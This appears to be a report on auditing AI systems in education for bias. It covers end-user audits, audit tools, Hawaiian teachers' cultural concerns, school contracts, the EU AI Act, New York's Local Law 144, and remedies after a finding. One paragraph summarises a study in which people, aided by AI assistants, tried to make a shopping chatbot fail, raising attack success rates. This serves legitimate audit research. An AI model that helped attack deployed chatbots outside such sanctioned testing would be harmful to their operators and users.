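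Comparing outputs helped them notice faults. One student saw nothing wrong with images of "Pakistani people" until they compared them with images of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Of the 164 reports, 74% compared two prompts.

The reports covered some groups much better than others. Of the 205 labels students used to mark who was affected, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. No report was labelled with both education and disability. WeAudit highlighted neglected topics, and 12 students said that seeing others' topics had nudged them towards less explored ones, but the imbalance remained. A lack of reports about disabled students is therefore weak evidence that a system serves them well.

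AI assistants can help auditors search more widely for failures, but auditors may then rely less on their own judgement. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping chatbot fail, both with and without AI help. The assistants suggested prompts, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the assistant's verdict and draft with little change, so the audit could miss whatever the assistant missed. The researchers also interviewed four industry practitioners, who wanted to evaluate the assistants too.

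| Tool | What the user supplies | What the tool returns | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 | Code, and a table of decisions, correct answers and groups | Rates by group, and ways to reduce a gap | Covers model training, and deployment if someone logs outcomes; omits how people collected the data |
| Aequitas | A similar table | A report comparing groups | Covers a model's decisions; omits data collection and how staff use the results |
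| FairCompass | Data on people, groups and outcomes | Charts of subgroups and help in choosing a measure | Covers the model; omits data collection and how staff use the results |
| IndieLabel | About 20 ratings and half an hour | Topics where the system and the user disagree, and a report | Covers the trained model; omits data collection and later decisions |
| WeAudit | Prompts, and descriptions of harm | Side-by-side outputs, reports and discussion | Covers a released system's output; omits data, training and later decisions |

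### Where tools are scarce

The largest survey of audit tools in this report is *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024). The researchers catalogued 390 tools, counting documents and databases as well as software, and interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools. They sorted the tools by the audit step each one supports.

| Step | Number of tools |
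|---|---|
| Setting standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Advocating for change | 13 |
| Getting access to models and data from their owners | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

(These counts come from the paper's text. Its summary table gives slightly higher ones for most steps.)

The first two steps account for about five times as many tools as discovering harms, advocacy and communication combined. Of the 184 tools for setting standards, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, and only six help people affected by a system take part in setting its standards. Of the 116 tools for analysing performance, only 27 measure fairness. The researchers found no tool for managing or cleaning audit data, although one government auditor said that working out what the tables and columns meant was 90% of the work.

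A low count of tools doesn't always mean a serious gap. An auditor can report results with a word processor, so two tools for communication may be enough. Access to data matters more, because an outside auditor can't calculate anything without it. Journalists in the study wrote their own programs to collect data from websites and had to keep repairing them. The researchers searched mainly in English and acknowledge that they probably missed tools from elsewhere.

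*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 follow-up that draws on the same number of interviews and over 400 tools, describes the same gaps and adds one about language. In its tests, the performance of language models varied considerably across six languages. A fairness tool tried only in English may therefore be unreliable in a bilingual school.

Few of these tools repeat an audit automatically. Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge Finalists* describes one that does. Every week, it tests Google's commercial sentiment analysis service on an open dataset and publishes the results as a timeline. A timeline can reveal that a supplier has changed its model, but an auditor who wants to limit false alarms also needs statistical methods for repeated testing.

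Schools often rely on checklists when they buy software. Syed (2026), in *TEAS*, observes that one such list tells schools to ask vendors how they control bias but gives no method for checking the answer. Syed runs an educational technology company and is promoting a rival standard, but the criticism is fair. A school could ask the vendor for error rates by group, then use one of the libraries to recalculate them from its own students' data.

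### What teachers in Hawaiʻi wanted to check

Many harms in education don't fit in a table of decisions. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied a clear example. Public schools in Hawaiʻi must include Hawaiian language and culture in their teaching, and many of their teachers now prepare lessons with AI. In March 2025, the researchers held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which has a programme taught in Hawaiian. Fifteen of the teachers already used AI in their teaching, most often for lesson plans, and about 40% of the group used it for tasks involving Hawaiian culture.

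The teachers discussed their concerns, looked at output from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and sketched tools that would help them find faults. The researchers grouped the cultural faults the teachers described into five kinds.

| Kind of misrepresentation | Example |
|---|---|
| False information | ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui |
| Superficial references | A mathematics puzzle for Honolulu pupils was about picking pineapples |
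| A Western point of view | Accounts of the American takeover left out Queen Liliʻuokalani's perspective |
| Too little diversity | Pictures of a classroom in Hawaiʻi showed only children who looked Polynesian |
| Culture as a thing of the past | A picture of *hukilau*, a traditional way of fishing, looked like an old line drawing |

The pineapple puzzle shows why a general check might miss these faults. Its arithmetic may be sound, and many people associate pineapples with Hawaiʻi. But pineapple plantations played a part in the islands' colonisation, and one teacher said that pineapples "don't represent us at all". Teachers would have preferred taro, a traditional food crop.

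Fixing one fault can also cause another. If a picture of a classroom in Hawaii leaves out Hawaiian children, correcting it could produce a classroom with only Hawaiian children, which misrepresents a state with many ethnic groups. A tool that only counted Hawaiian faces would rate the corrected picture as a success.

These workshops are good evidence that such faults exist and that some teachers care about them, but much weaker evidence of how common the faults are. The teachers volunteered to stay after school, and the researchers showed them only AI output about Hawaiʻi, which made cultural problems more likely to come up. Still, half the teachers said they had seen biased output in their earlier work with AI. Teachers also worried about cheating and lost jobs, but the researchers focused on culture because audit tools seemed more useful there.

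### Three designs and what they would take to build

One group of teachers wanted to trace a source back through its author, the author's teacher, and that teacher's own teacher. "You're always going back to who was their teacher?" one participant explained. An ordinary citation would not meet this need because it only shows where a claim appears. That is useful when the reader can check the claim against a right answer, but traditional Hawaiian stories and proverbs can have several legitimate interpretations. A chatbot could accurately cite two books for opposite readings of the same proverb, and the teacher would still not know which to trust.

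This tool would have to connect each answer to its sources, which Zhao and colleagues consider an unsolved technical problem, although software can already search for related documents. A related document may support an answer even if the model didn't learn the answer from it, so the tool should label supporting documents differently from the documents the model learned from. People with cultural knowledge would also have to assemble a collection of trusted sources, record each author's teachers and decide who may add to the collection. Some of the knowledge exists only in speech, so no search of written documents will find it.

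Another design was a small chart showing which perspectives an answer includes and which it omits. Software could identify the main topics in a text, classify the position it takes on each, and compare the result with a list of known perspectives. Omissions are harder to detect, because nobody can list every perspective that a text leaves out. In a more practical version, the teacher names a perspective and the tool checks for it. That would help only teachers who already know of the missing perspective, such as the Queen's.

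The chart could also mislead pupils. If it shows a false account of the takeover as 60% of the answer and a true one as 40%, they may conclude that both are matters of opinion. A single "Hawaiian perspective" would be misleading too. One teacher had read Hawaiian-language newspapers that described surfing as bad.

The third design, a button for flagging harmful output, is the easiest to program. Teachers wanted a bright warning on faulty answers and a way for pupils to mark a passage and say what kind of bias they saw. Deciding which flags are right is difficult. When the researchers showed a faulty picture of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, teachers in one workshop said they had never heard of it. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop said many new arrivals from the mainland would use such a picture "without thinking twice".

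The researchers combined these ideas in a design for a browser extension that would work with any chatbot. A teacher could look up a source's lineage, report a fault, search earlier reports, or pass a doubtful case to someone with more knowledge. All reports would stay on local computers. The design exists only as drawings, so nobody knows whether it would help teachers find more faults. The researchers had planned a general tool for teachers across Hawaiʻi but dropped it after the workshops because they feared it would flatten knowledge that belongs to particular places and families.

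### Teenagers as auditors

Students notice some faults that adults miss, but what they look for depends heavily on how adults introduce the task. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions. Breaking meant getting a result they disagreed with or thought was wrong or potentially harmful. After a first round, the teenagers had a 15-minute lesson on bias, then did a second round about half as long as the first.

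Several of the teenagers used knowledge that few professional auditors have. One who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated picture were impossible. Another noticed that a shark was the wrong species. Two tested "brain rot", a slang term that one of them chose because only people her age used it. The researchers agreed with all 32 written entries in which teenagers said they had broken the AI.

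The lesson greatly changed what they tested.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 11% | 48% |
| Prompts that checked a fact | 17% | 5% |
| Problems found that were harmful bias | 35% | 70% |
| Problems found that were misinformation | 40% | 23% |

Before the lesson, one of the two groups tried no identity prompts. Afterwards, the teenagers found proportionally more bias and less misinformation. The researchers see the change as evidence of a deeper understanding of AI. It may also be simple imitation, because the lesson's examples were about identity, such as an image search for "secretary" that returned mostly white women. No comparison group practised without the lesson. For an audit, the safest plan is to let students explore freely before they see any examples, and then to give different groups different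 examples.

The study can't show what share of faults the teenagers missed, because nobody had a full list of faults to compare with their findings. Fifteen of the 17 were girls, and most had experience with computing. The workshops took place just before a US presidential election, which probably explains many of the political prompts. Solyst and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Morales-Navarro and colleagues in which teenagers found potentially harmful biases in their classmates' AI projects. That task may suit a school better, since students can talk to the developer and see whether a fix works.

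### Designing a tool for one use

The experts in Fenu and colleagues' 2022 study asked for tools fitted to each educational application. Suppose a district wants an audit tool for software that comments on students' essays. Before showing teachers and students any software, the designers should ask them what has gone wrong, then turn each complaint into something an auditor can recognise. For example, "The comments are unfair to English learners" might become "the comment corrects grammar but ignores a weak argument". Auditors can use a code library to check complaints about scores, but someone has to read the comments to check complaints about their content.

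The designers choose auditors who have the knowledge needed to judge each harm. Teachers of English learners can judge whether a comment would help with revision, and former English learners can say how it feels to receive one. But auditors may not think to use what they know. In Deng and colleagues' preliminary study, most of the 11 users did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to, so the report form should ask auditors about their experience.

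The check also has to fit into a teacher's day. WeAudit's students took more than 12 minutes on average to submit their first report, which is too long for a routine task. A shorter version could show each teacher one randomly chosen comment a week, with a few questions that take three minutes to answer. For 40 teachers, that is two hours a week in total. If they flag one comment in ten, a specialist who spends 15 minutes on each flag would need another hour.

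Random selection would also fill the main gap in end-user audits by letting the district estimate how common a fault is. After ten weeks, the teachers would have read 400 comments. If the specialist confirmed a fault in 24 of them, the estimated rate would be 6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. This estimate would be too low if teachers overlooked some faults.

Each report should go to someone who can act on it. A teacher can reject a single comment, the person who manages the software can change the prompt, and only the supplier can change the model. The report should include the exact output, the prompt, the software version and the harm, so that the recipient can reproduce the fault and test the repair. Zhao and colleagues found that teachers wanted to decide whether a lesson plan was suitable for their class, or whether to use AI at all, but rarely wanted to influence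 AI companies. A good tool would support those decisions even if the supplier never replied.

Before relying on the tool, the district should test whether it helps people find real faults. Developers often skip this step. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications and found that most evaluations looked at whether a tool was easy to use, not whether it changed how people developed AI. For the essay comments, specialists who had no part in the design could prepare 30 examples, 10 with a fault. Teachers would then check the examples with or without the tool. The results below are invented.

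| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Sound comments wrongly flagged, out of 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Share of flags that were right | 67% | 47% |

This tool helps teachers find more faults but also quadruples the false alarms, so the specialist's workload would more than double. The district would need to decide whether the three extra faults were worth the extra work. Some planted faults should be of kinds the designers did not have in mind, because a tool may direct attention away from them. If the tool includes an AI assistant, the test should also include wrong suggestions from it, to measure how often teachers accept them.

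### Labour, expertise and control

End-user audits can become unpaid quality control for a company's product. Students in the WeAudit study tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and some who submitted few reports wrote especially valuable ones. Paying for each report would leave much of this work unpaid. Paying by the hour is fairer, although one practitioner worried that some people would only pretend to explore. Teachers in Hawaiʻi received a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop, but a permanent tool would need ongoing funding for such payments.

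Deng and colleagues suggest smaller tasks because people like different parts of the work. Of the nine students who commented most often on others' reports, seven had submitted only one or two reports of their own. Supporters also point out that auditors learn from the task. Four months later, 15 of the 17 students who answered a follow-up survey said it had changed their awareness of AI's harms, though students who learned nothing were probably less likely to answer. Even if the benefit is real, it better justifies putting an audit in a lesson than asking teachers to work for free. A district should include checking time when it estimates how much time the software saves. If an AI lesson plan saves a teacher 20 minutes but takes 25 minutes to check, writing the plan without AI is faster.

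Uneven expertise is harder to solve with money. A majority vote works badly when only a few people understand a harm. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers to review the students' reports, and on average about 80% of reviewers said they could understand why the student found the output harmful. But in a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm and most reviewers did not. The researchers suspect that few of the reviewers belonged to the same groups as the students who wrote these reports.

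Zhao and colleagues propose giving more authority to people with more cultural knowledge and letting newcomers begin with simpler tasks. This is better than voting on factual questions, such as whether ChatGPT has mixed up two stories. But it could leave a few Native Hawaiian teachers checking everyone else's lessons. It also doesn't settle disputes among people who know the subject well. Some of IndieLabel's users objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when someone used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. In such cases, the tool should record both views and name the person who makes the final decision.

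Keeping a community's data under its own control protects it but limits what an audit can change. Some teachers in the Hawaiian-language programme already avoid posting their materials online because they fear misuse, and a database of trusted stories would be useful to any company training a model. If all the reports stay on local computers, however, the supplier can't learn from them. A community could release a description of a fault and keep the sources that prove it private, although the supplier would then have to accept part of the evidence without checking it. Teachers at the workshops also disagreed about who should be in charge. Those in one workshop preferred state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third wanted each school to decide.

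Zhao and colleagues accept that their five kinds of misrepresentation and three designs may not apply to other communities, but argue that their broader lesson, that tools should follow local values, applies elsewhere. The workshops make this plausible by showing what an ordinary citation tool would leave out, but nobody has tested whether a local tool finds more faults than a general one. A local finding is useful even if it doesn't generalize, because a lesson that confuses two stories about Māui needs correcting whether or not schools elsewhere have the same problem. Districts can share the parts that don't depend on culture, such as the report form and the comparison screen, and replace the examples and reviewers. To claim that a fault affects one group more than another, they would still need a random sample and a code library.

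## Who audits, what the law requires and what follows a finding

A teacher or auditor who finds a fault can rarely fix it alone. The next step depends on who ran the audit and what the contract and the law allow them to demand.

### Access, independence and power

| Who runs the audit | Access | Independence | Power to force change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff of the supplier or the school | Supplier's staff can see everything, and school staff see what the supplier shares | Weak, because they report to the people who built or chose the system | Their managers can change the system or stop using it at once |
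| A firm that the supplier hires | Whatever the supplier allows | Limited, because the supplier picks the firm and may keep the report private | None, unless the supplier agrees |
| Outside researchers, journalists or an auditor hired by the school | Often only the outputs, unless a contract grants more | Strong | Publicity, or the school's rights under its contract |
| A regulator | Documents and sometimes systems, where the law allows | Usually strong | Orders and fines, if it has the staff to use them |

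Auditors with good access may still lack control. Upstart gave investigators access to its lending model but updated it before they had finished. A regulator can also end up auditing its own work, as Ofqual did when it designed England's 2020 grading formula and ran the equality analysis of its results. Asking whether auditors helped to choose or build the system, and who can stop them from publishing, is more useful than asking what kind of organisation they work for.

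A district can have its own staff run the weekly and termly checks, then bring in an outside auditor once a year to pick a few of those checks at random and repeat them from the original logs. Because staff can't predict which checks the auditor will pick, they have a reason to do all of them properly.

### Two procedures for repeated audits

Accounting researchers introduced continuous auditing in 1989. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) apply the idea to AI in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*. They define continuous auditing of AI as an electronic system that supports auditors by automatically checking an AI system against norms and standards in nearly real time. They expect it to suit internal auditors best, because it needs constant access.

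In a school, such software could read each day's logs and alert the auditor to anything outside agreed limits. It might detect within a day that a model's version had changed, or that a quality filter was rejecting twice as many recordings from one group as before. It couldn't calculate a reading screener's false negative rate in real time, because a specialist has to assess the children first.

Minkkinen and colleagues gave published audit tools and frameworks a point for each of six criteria they met: real-time operation, regular repetition, data collection, automation, criteria set in advance and a basis in legal requirements. They rated seven of 35 as highly suitable, with five or six points, though their table of scores lists eight of 38. Some scores look generous. Fairlearn got five points, including one for data collection, although its users have to supply the data. The researchers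 assessed published descriptions and ran no trial, so the study provides no evidence that continuous auditing finds more unfairness than a yearly audit.

Brackmann, in *Keeping AI in Check*, proposes a procedure called SCARPI, which relies more on people. It has four phases, which an organisation repeats:

1. **Define Scope.** The organisation records the audit's aims, criteria, methods, team and timetable, and asks outsiders such as researchers and users which harms to look for.
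2. **Collect and Assess.** The team interviews people, tests the system and compares the evidence with the criteria.
3. **Reflect and Plan.** The team draws conclusions and plans repairs. It records its reasons in a design history file.
4. **Implement.** Developers make the repairs. New problems normally wait for the next cycle, but after a critical failure, such as unlawful discrimination, a governing body must halt the system or restore an earlier version, and a new audit starts immediately.

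The organisation then publishes a transparency statement, a version of the history file without trade secrets. The statement can include the fairness measures in use and any known biases that remain.

Brackmann developed SCARPI from 57 publications and acknowledges that it has not been evaluated empirically. A school that adopts it should set the threshold for a critical failure in the first phase. Under SCARPI, the organisation sets it in the third phase, after seeing the evidence, so managers could set it just above the disparity they found.

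### When several suppliers built the system

Suppose a district buys a reading tool from a company that rents the speech recogniser from a second company and licenses the word list from a third. The district sets the cut-off score for extra help. When the tool marks down children who speak a certain dialect, each company blames another, and the seller also blames the district's cut-off.

The family shouldn't have to settle this dispute. The school decided which children got help, so it should answer to the family. The company that sold the finished tool should answer to the school for how the parts work together, and can try to recover its costs from its own suppliers. The contract should make the company responsible for the results of the whole tool. If it requires only that each component meet its specification, the tool can fail without anyone breaking the contract.

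| Contract term | What the school should secure |
|---|---|
| Logs | Every component's output and version for each student, including students a component dropped, in a form the school can export |
| Version notices | Notice of any change to a model, prompt, rule or word list, for example 30 days ahead, with both versions available for comparison |
| Test access | An account with the same settings as the live system, and permission to publish results and share them with other schools |
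| Help with tracing | A deadline for the seller to investigate a disparity, including in components it bought from others |
| Right to suspend | Permission to stop using one component or the whole tool during an investigation, without a penalty |

A seller that rents its language model from another company may be unable to promise 30 days' notice of changes, because the model's owner can change or withdraw it sooner. The seller can still promise to pass on any notice it receives, and the school can suspend the tool if a change comes without warning.

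The right to suspend the software is of little use if nobody can take over its work. If the software marks 1,200 essays a term and a teacher needs ten minutes for each, suspending it for a term adds 200 hours of marking. The district should plan for that before it signs the contract.

### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on a system's provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. A school that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. The strictest rules in education apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for admissions and grading.

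As of December 2026, most of those rules do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Act's ban on software that infers students' emotions in schools has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

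If a system reaches the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but for other systems the exemption has no end date. A supplier that often replaces its model may lose the exemption, depending on which changes count as significant.

Once the rules apply, providers must check their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. *Article 72* (Springlex, 2024) also requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This comes close to a duty of continuous auditing, but it leaves much of the method to the provider. The Commission's template for a monitoring plan, due by September 2027, will be voluntary.

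The Act does not require an outside audit before an education system goes on sale. Providers assess themselves through "internal control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 43*), without a notified body, which is an outside organisation that checks products against the law. Public bodies that enforce equality law can request documents through the national authority that supervises AI products, but they will find little on education systems until providers have to produce those documents.

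The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a school that deploys a high-risk AI system to assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and to monitor how it works. If the school controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The school must also tell students when the system helps to make decisions about them, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is too short for auditing dropout predictions, so the school should keep those logs longer if data protection law allows it. According to EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, public bodies that deploy a system must also assess its impact on fundamental rights.

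A school district that writes a prompt to make a general chatbot grade coursework gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The district then becomes a provider and takes on the provider's duties, even if it didn't intend to. The chatbot's maker must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. The district should check for this restriction before writing the prompt.

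The Act requires companies that assemble systems to have a written agreement with their component suppliers, covering information, technical access and help. The amendment added fines for breaking this rule. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The agreement gives these rights to the company, so a school that wants them needs its own contract.

A new Article 4a already helps auditors by letting deployers as well as providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A school that relies on this article must show that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, document its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Other parties may not receive or access the data,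 so a school should get legal advice before it involves an outside auditor.

### Which school tools count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Purpose | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Software that evaluates applications or decides who is eligible for a scholarship | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements |
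| Assessment | Software that proposes marks counting towards a final grade | A language app that students choose to use and that leads to no qualification |
| Placement | Software that recommends a course level or special education placement to staff | Course suggestions for students, based on interests they enter themselves |
| Exams | Software that watches for cheating during a test | A plagiarism check on homework |

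Some tools in these areas can be exempt from the rules if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as averaging marks given by teachers. The provider decides whether its tool qualifies, but must document that decision, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. The exemption doesn't apply to tools that profile individual students.

Whether a reading tool is high-risk depends on its use. The Commission considers such a tool outside the rules if only learners use its feedback. But the Act's text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers software that evaluates learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A tool whose accuracy rate determines a child's next passage is therefore probably high-risk. The Commission gives no example of a dropout warning system like Wisconsin's, so the status of such systems is less clear.

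### American law and schools

American federal law has no general requirement for schools to audit software for fairness, but civil rights laws still apply when software helps make a decision. Schools that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, colour or national origin (Title VI of the Civil Rights Act), by sex (Title IX) or by disability (Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act).

An audit result alone will rarely win a racial discrimination case. Since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, families who sue under Title VI have had to prove intentional discrimination, and a gap in error rates seldom proves intent. Federal agencies used to do more to challenge neutral rules with unequal effects, but an executive order of April 2025 told them to give such cases low priority. FERPA, the federal student privacy law, gives parents the right to see their child's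 education records and ask for corrections.

State rules vary. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered AI decisions about access to education, but legislators postponed it before it took effect, so districts there need to check the current version. In New York, the State Comptroller found in 2025 that the state had no effective framework for governing its agencies' use of AI, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The article also reports that New York City relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. An auditor who relies on those disclosures will miss any tool an agency leaves out.

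### What New York City's compulsory audits achieved

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Its Local Law 144 covers software for hiring and promotion, not decisions about students, but it shows how a yearly audit requirement can work. Since July 2023, employers have had to get an independent audit within the year before they use such a tool, publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares the tool's results by race, by gender and by the two combined.

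*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have had no such tool, or may have hidden the report on an obscure page. It could also have decided that its tool was out of scope, because the law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Two employers could use the same model and have different duties, depending on how much weight each said it gave the score. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law.

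In December 2025 the State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency handled complaints inconsistently, reviewed the published audits inadequately and agreed to most of the recommendations.

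The law has other limits that better enforcement would not remove. An employer that publishes a large disparity has complied with this law even if it never fixes the disparity. The audit compares selection rates, so a similar audit for schools would pass the invented reading screener that missed most of the English learners who needed help. A yearly deadline is also slow for software that may change several times a year.

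A school system that copied the idea could avoid some of these problems. It could list the tools that need an audit instead of letting each school decide, keep all the reports in one public register, and require a written response to every disparity above a set limit.

### How a system can look fairer than it is

Nearly all the audits that the New York investigators found reported a ratio above 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Suppose 40 employers each audit one tool and half the tools fail. If 15 employers whose tools passed and one whose tool failed publish their reports, 94% of the published audits show a pass. To prevent this, a regulator can require employers to register each audit before it starts, so that it can tell when a report is missing.

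An employer that fears an audit would reveal a disparity has a financial reason not to commission one. The researchers calculate that breaking the New York law costs at most $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

Genuine records can mislead if the audited party chooses them. Suppose a scholarship tool selects 40% of native speakers but only 20% of English learners (200 of 1,000). The supplier gives the auditor records for 200 English learners, of whom 80 were selected and 120 were not. The selection rate now appears to be 40% for both groups. The auditor should draw the sample from the complete log and compare the number of entries in the log with the school's own list of applicants.

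The supplier might also run a different system during the audit. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. A supplier could give the audit account a better model or a more careful prompt. To check for this, the auditor takes random cases that students submitted through the live system, reruns them through the audit version and compares the results. If the two versions differ in 5% of cases, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor has to allow for any random variation in the software's answers.

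Submitting test cases through ordinary student accounts, on dates the supplier doesn't know, makes it harder for the supplier to give them special treatment. Keeping the test essays private prevents the supplier from tuning the software to them. These safeguards don't help if the supplier can veto publication of the findings, so the school should secure the right to publish before the audit begins.

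### What to do after a finding

The first decision is whether to keep the system running during the repair. It may be reasonable to keep using a tool that suggests practice exercises if teachers know about the fault and can easily change the exercises. A tool that decides who passes a course needs stricter treatment, because a wrong result can be hard to undo.

Restricting a tool means using it only for some purposes, such as commenting on drafts but not giving final marks. Restricting it for one group can create a new disparity. If teachers mark all the English learners' essays while software marks everyone else's, the English learners may wait a week longer for their results. Having teachers mark all work near the grade boundaries, regardless of the student's group, is often better.

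Withdrawing a tool makes sense when the school can't limit the harm or when the tool does little good. Wisconsin, for example, paused its dropout warnings and withdrew the data. Before withdrawing a tool, the school should check what will replace it, since human markers may have the same bias.

The school should report the finding to the supplier and any other schools it knows are using the tool. Once the European rules apply, a school that has reason to consider that a high-risk system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. The school doesn't have to prove harm first. Affected students and families should also learn what went wrong, which decisions it may have influenced and how to ask for a review. Article 26 requires a notice to students that software is in use, but that notice doesn't include this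 information.

A repair changes only future results, so the school must also reconsider past decisions. Suppose software has marked the coursework of 300 English learners, with a pass mark of 60, and an audit finds that some marks were up to eight points too low. Anyone who got between 52 and 59 might deserve to pass. If there are 45 such students and each piece of work takes 15 minutes to mark again, the review takes about 11 hours. Other students should also be able to request a re-mark, because the eight-point figure comes from a sample and some errors may be larger.

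The school should decide beforehand whether a review can lower a mark. England let students keep whichever 2020 grade was higher, which protected those who had relied on their results. The school also needs to check how each corrected mark affects later decisions, such as entry to an advanced course, and remove the old marks from any data used to train a new model.

Some decisions can't be reversed. A child who missed a year of reading help can be given help now, but can't recover the lost year. Financial compensation is another possible remedy, and the Dutch government chose it for the students affected by its grant checks.

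### A record that another auditor can check

A second auditor needs enough material to recalculate the main result and judge the choices behind it. The file should contain:

- the dated audit plan and any later changes to it
- the system map, with exact versions, prompts and cut-offs
- each component's output for every case, and the human judgements used as the standard
- the code and all the results, including tests that found no disparity
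- the number of people excluded, by group, and the reasons
- the school's response to each finding, and the results of the retest

The audit file should include the outputs even if it identifies the exact model, because the model's owner may have withdrawn it by the time someone wants to repeat the test. The file should also record who paid for the audit and who could change the report before publication.

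Privacy rules can conflict with this aim. A European school that uses ethnic data under Article 4a must eventually delete the data. Before then, a staff member who took no part in the audit can repeat the calculation. The school can keep the code, a signed note of the result and the counts for each group, except for groups so small that their counts could identify a student.

The same colleague can test whether the file is complete by repeating the audit from it without asking the original auditor any questions. If the auditor reported a false negative rate of 30% and the colleague gets 24%, the two should find the reason while the original records still exist.
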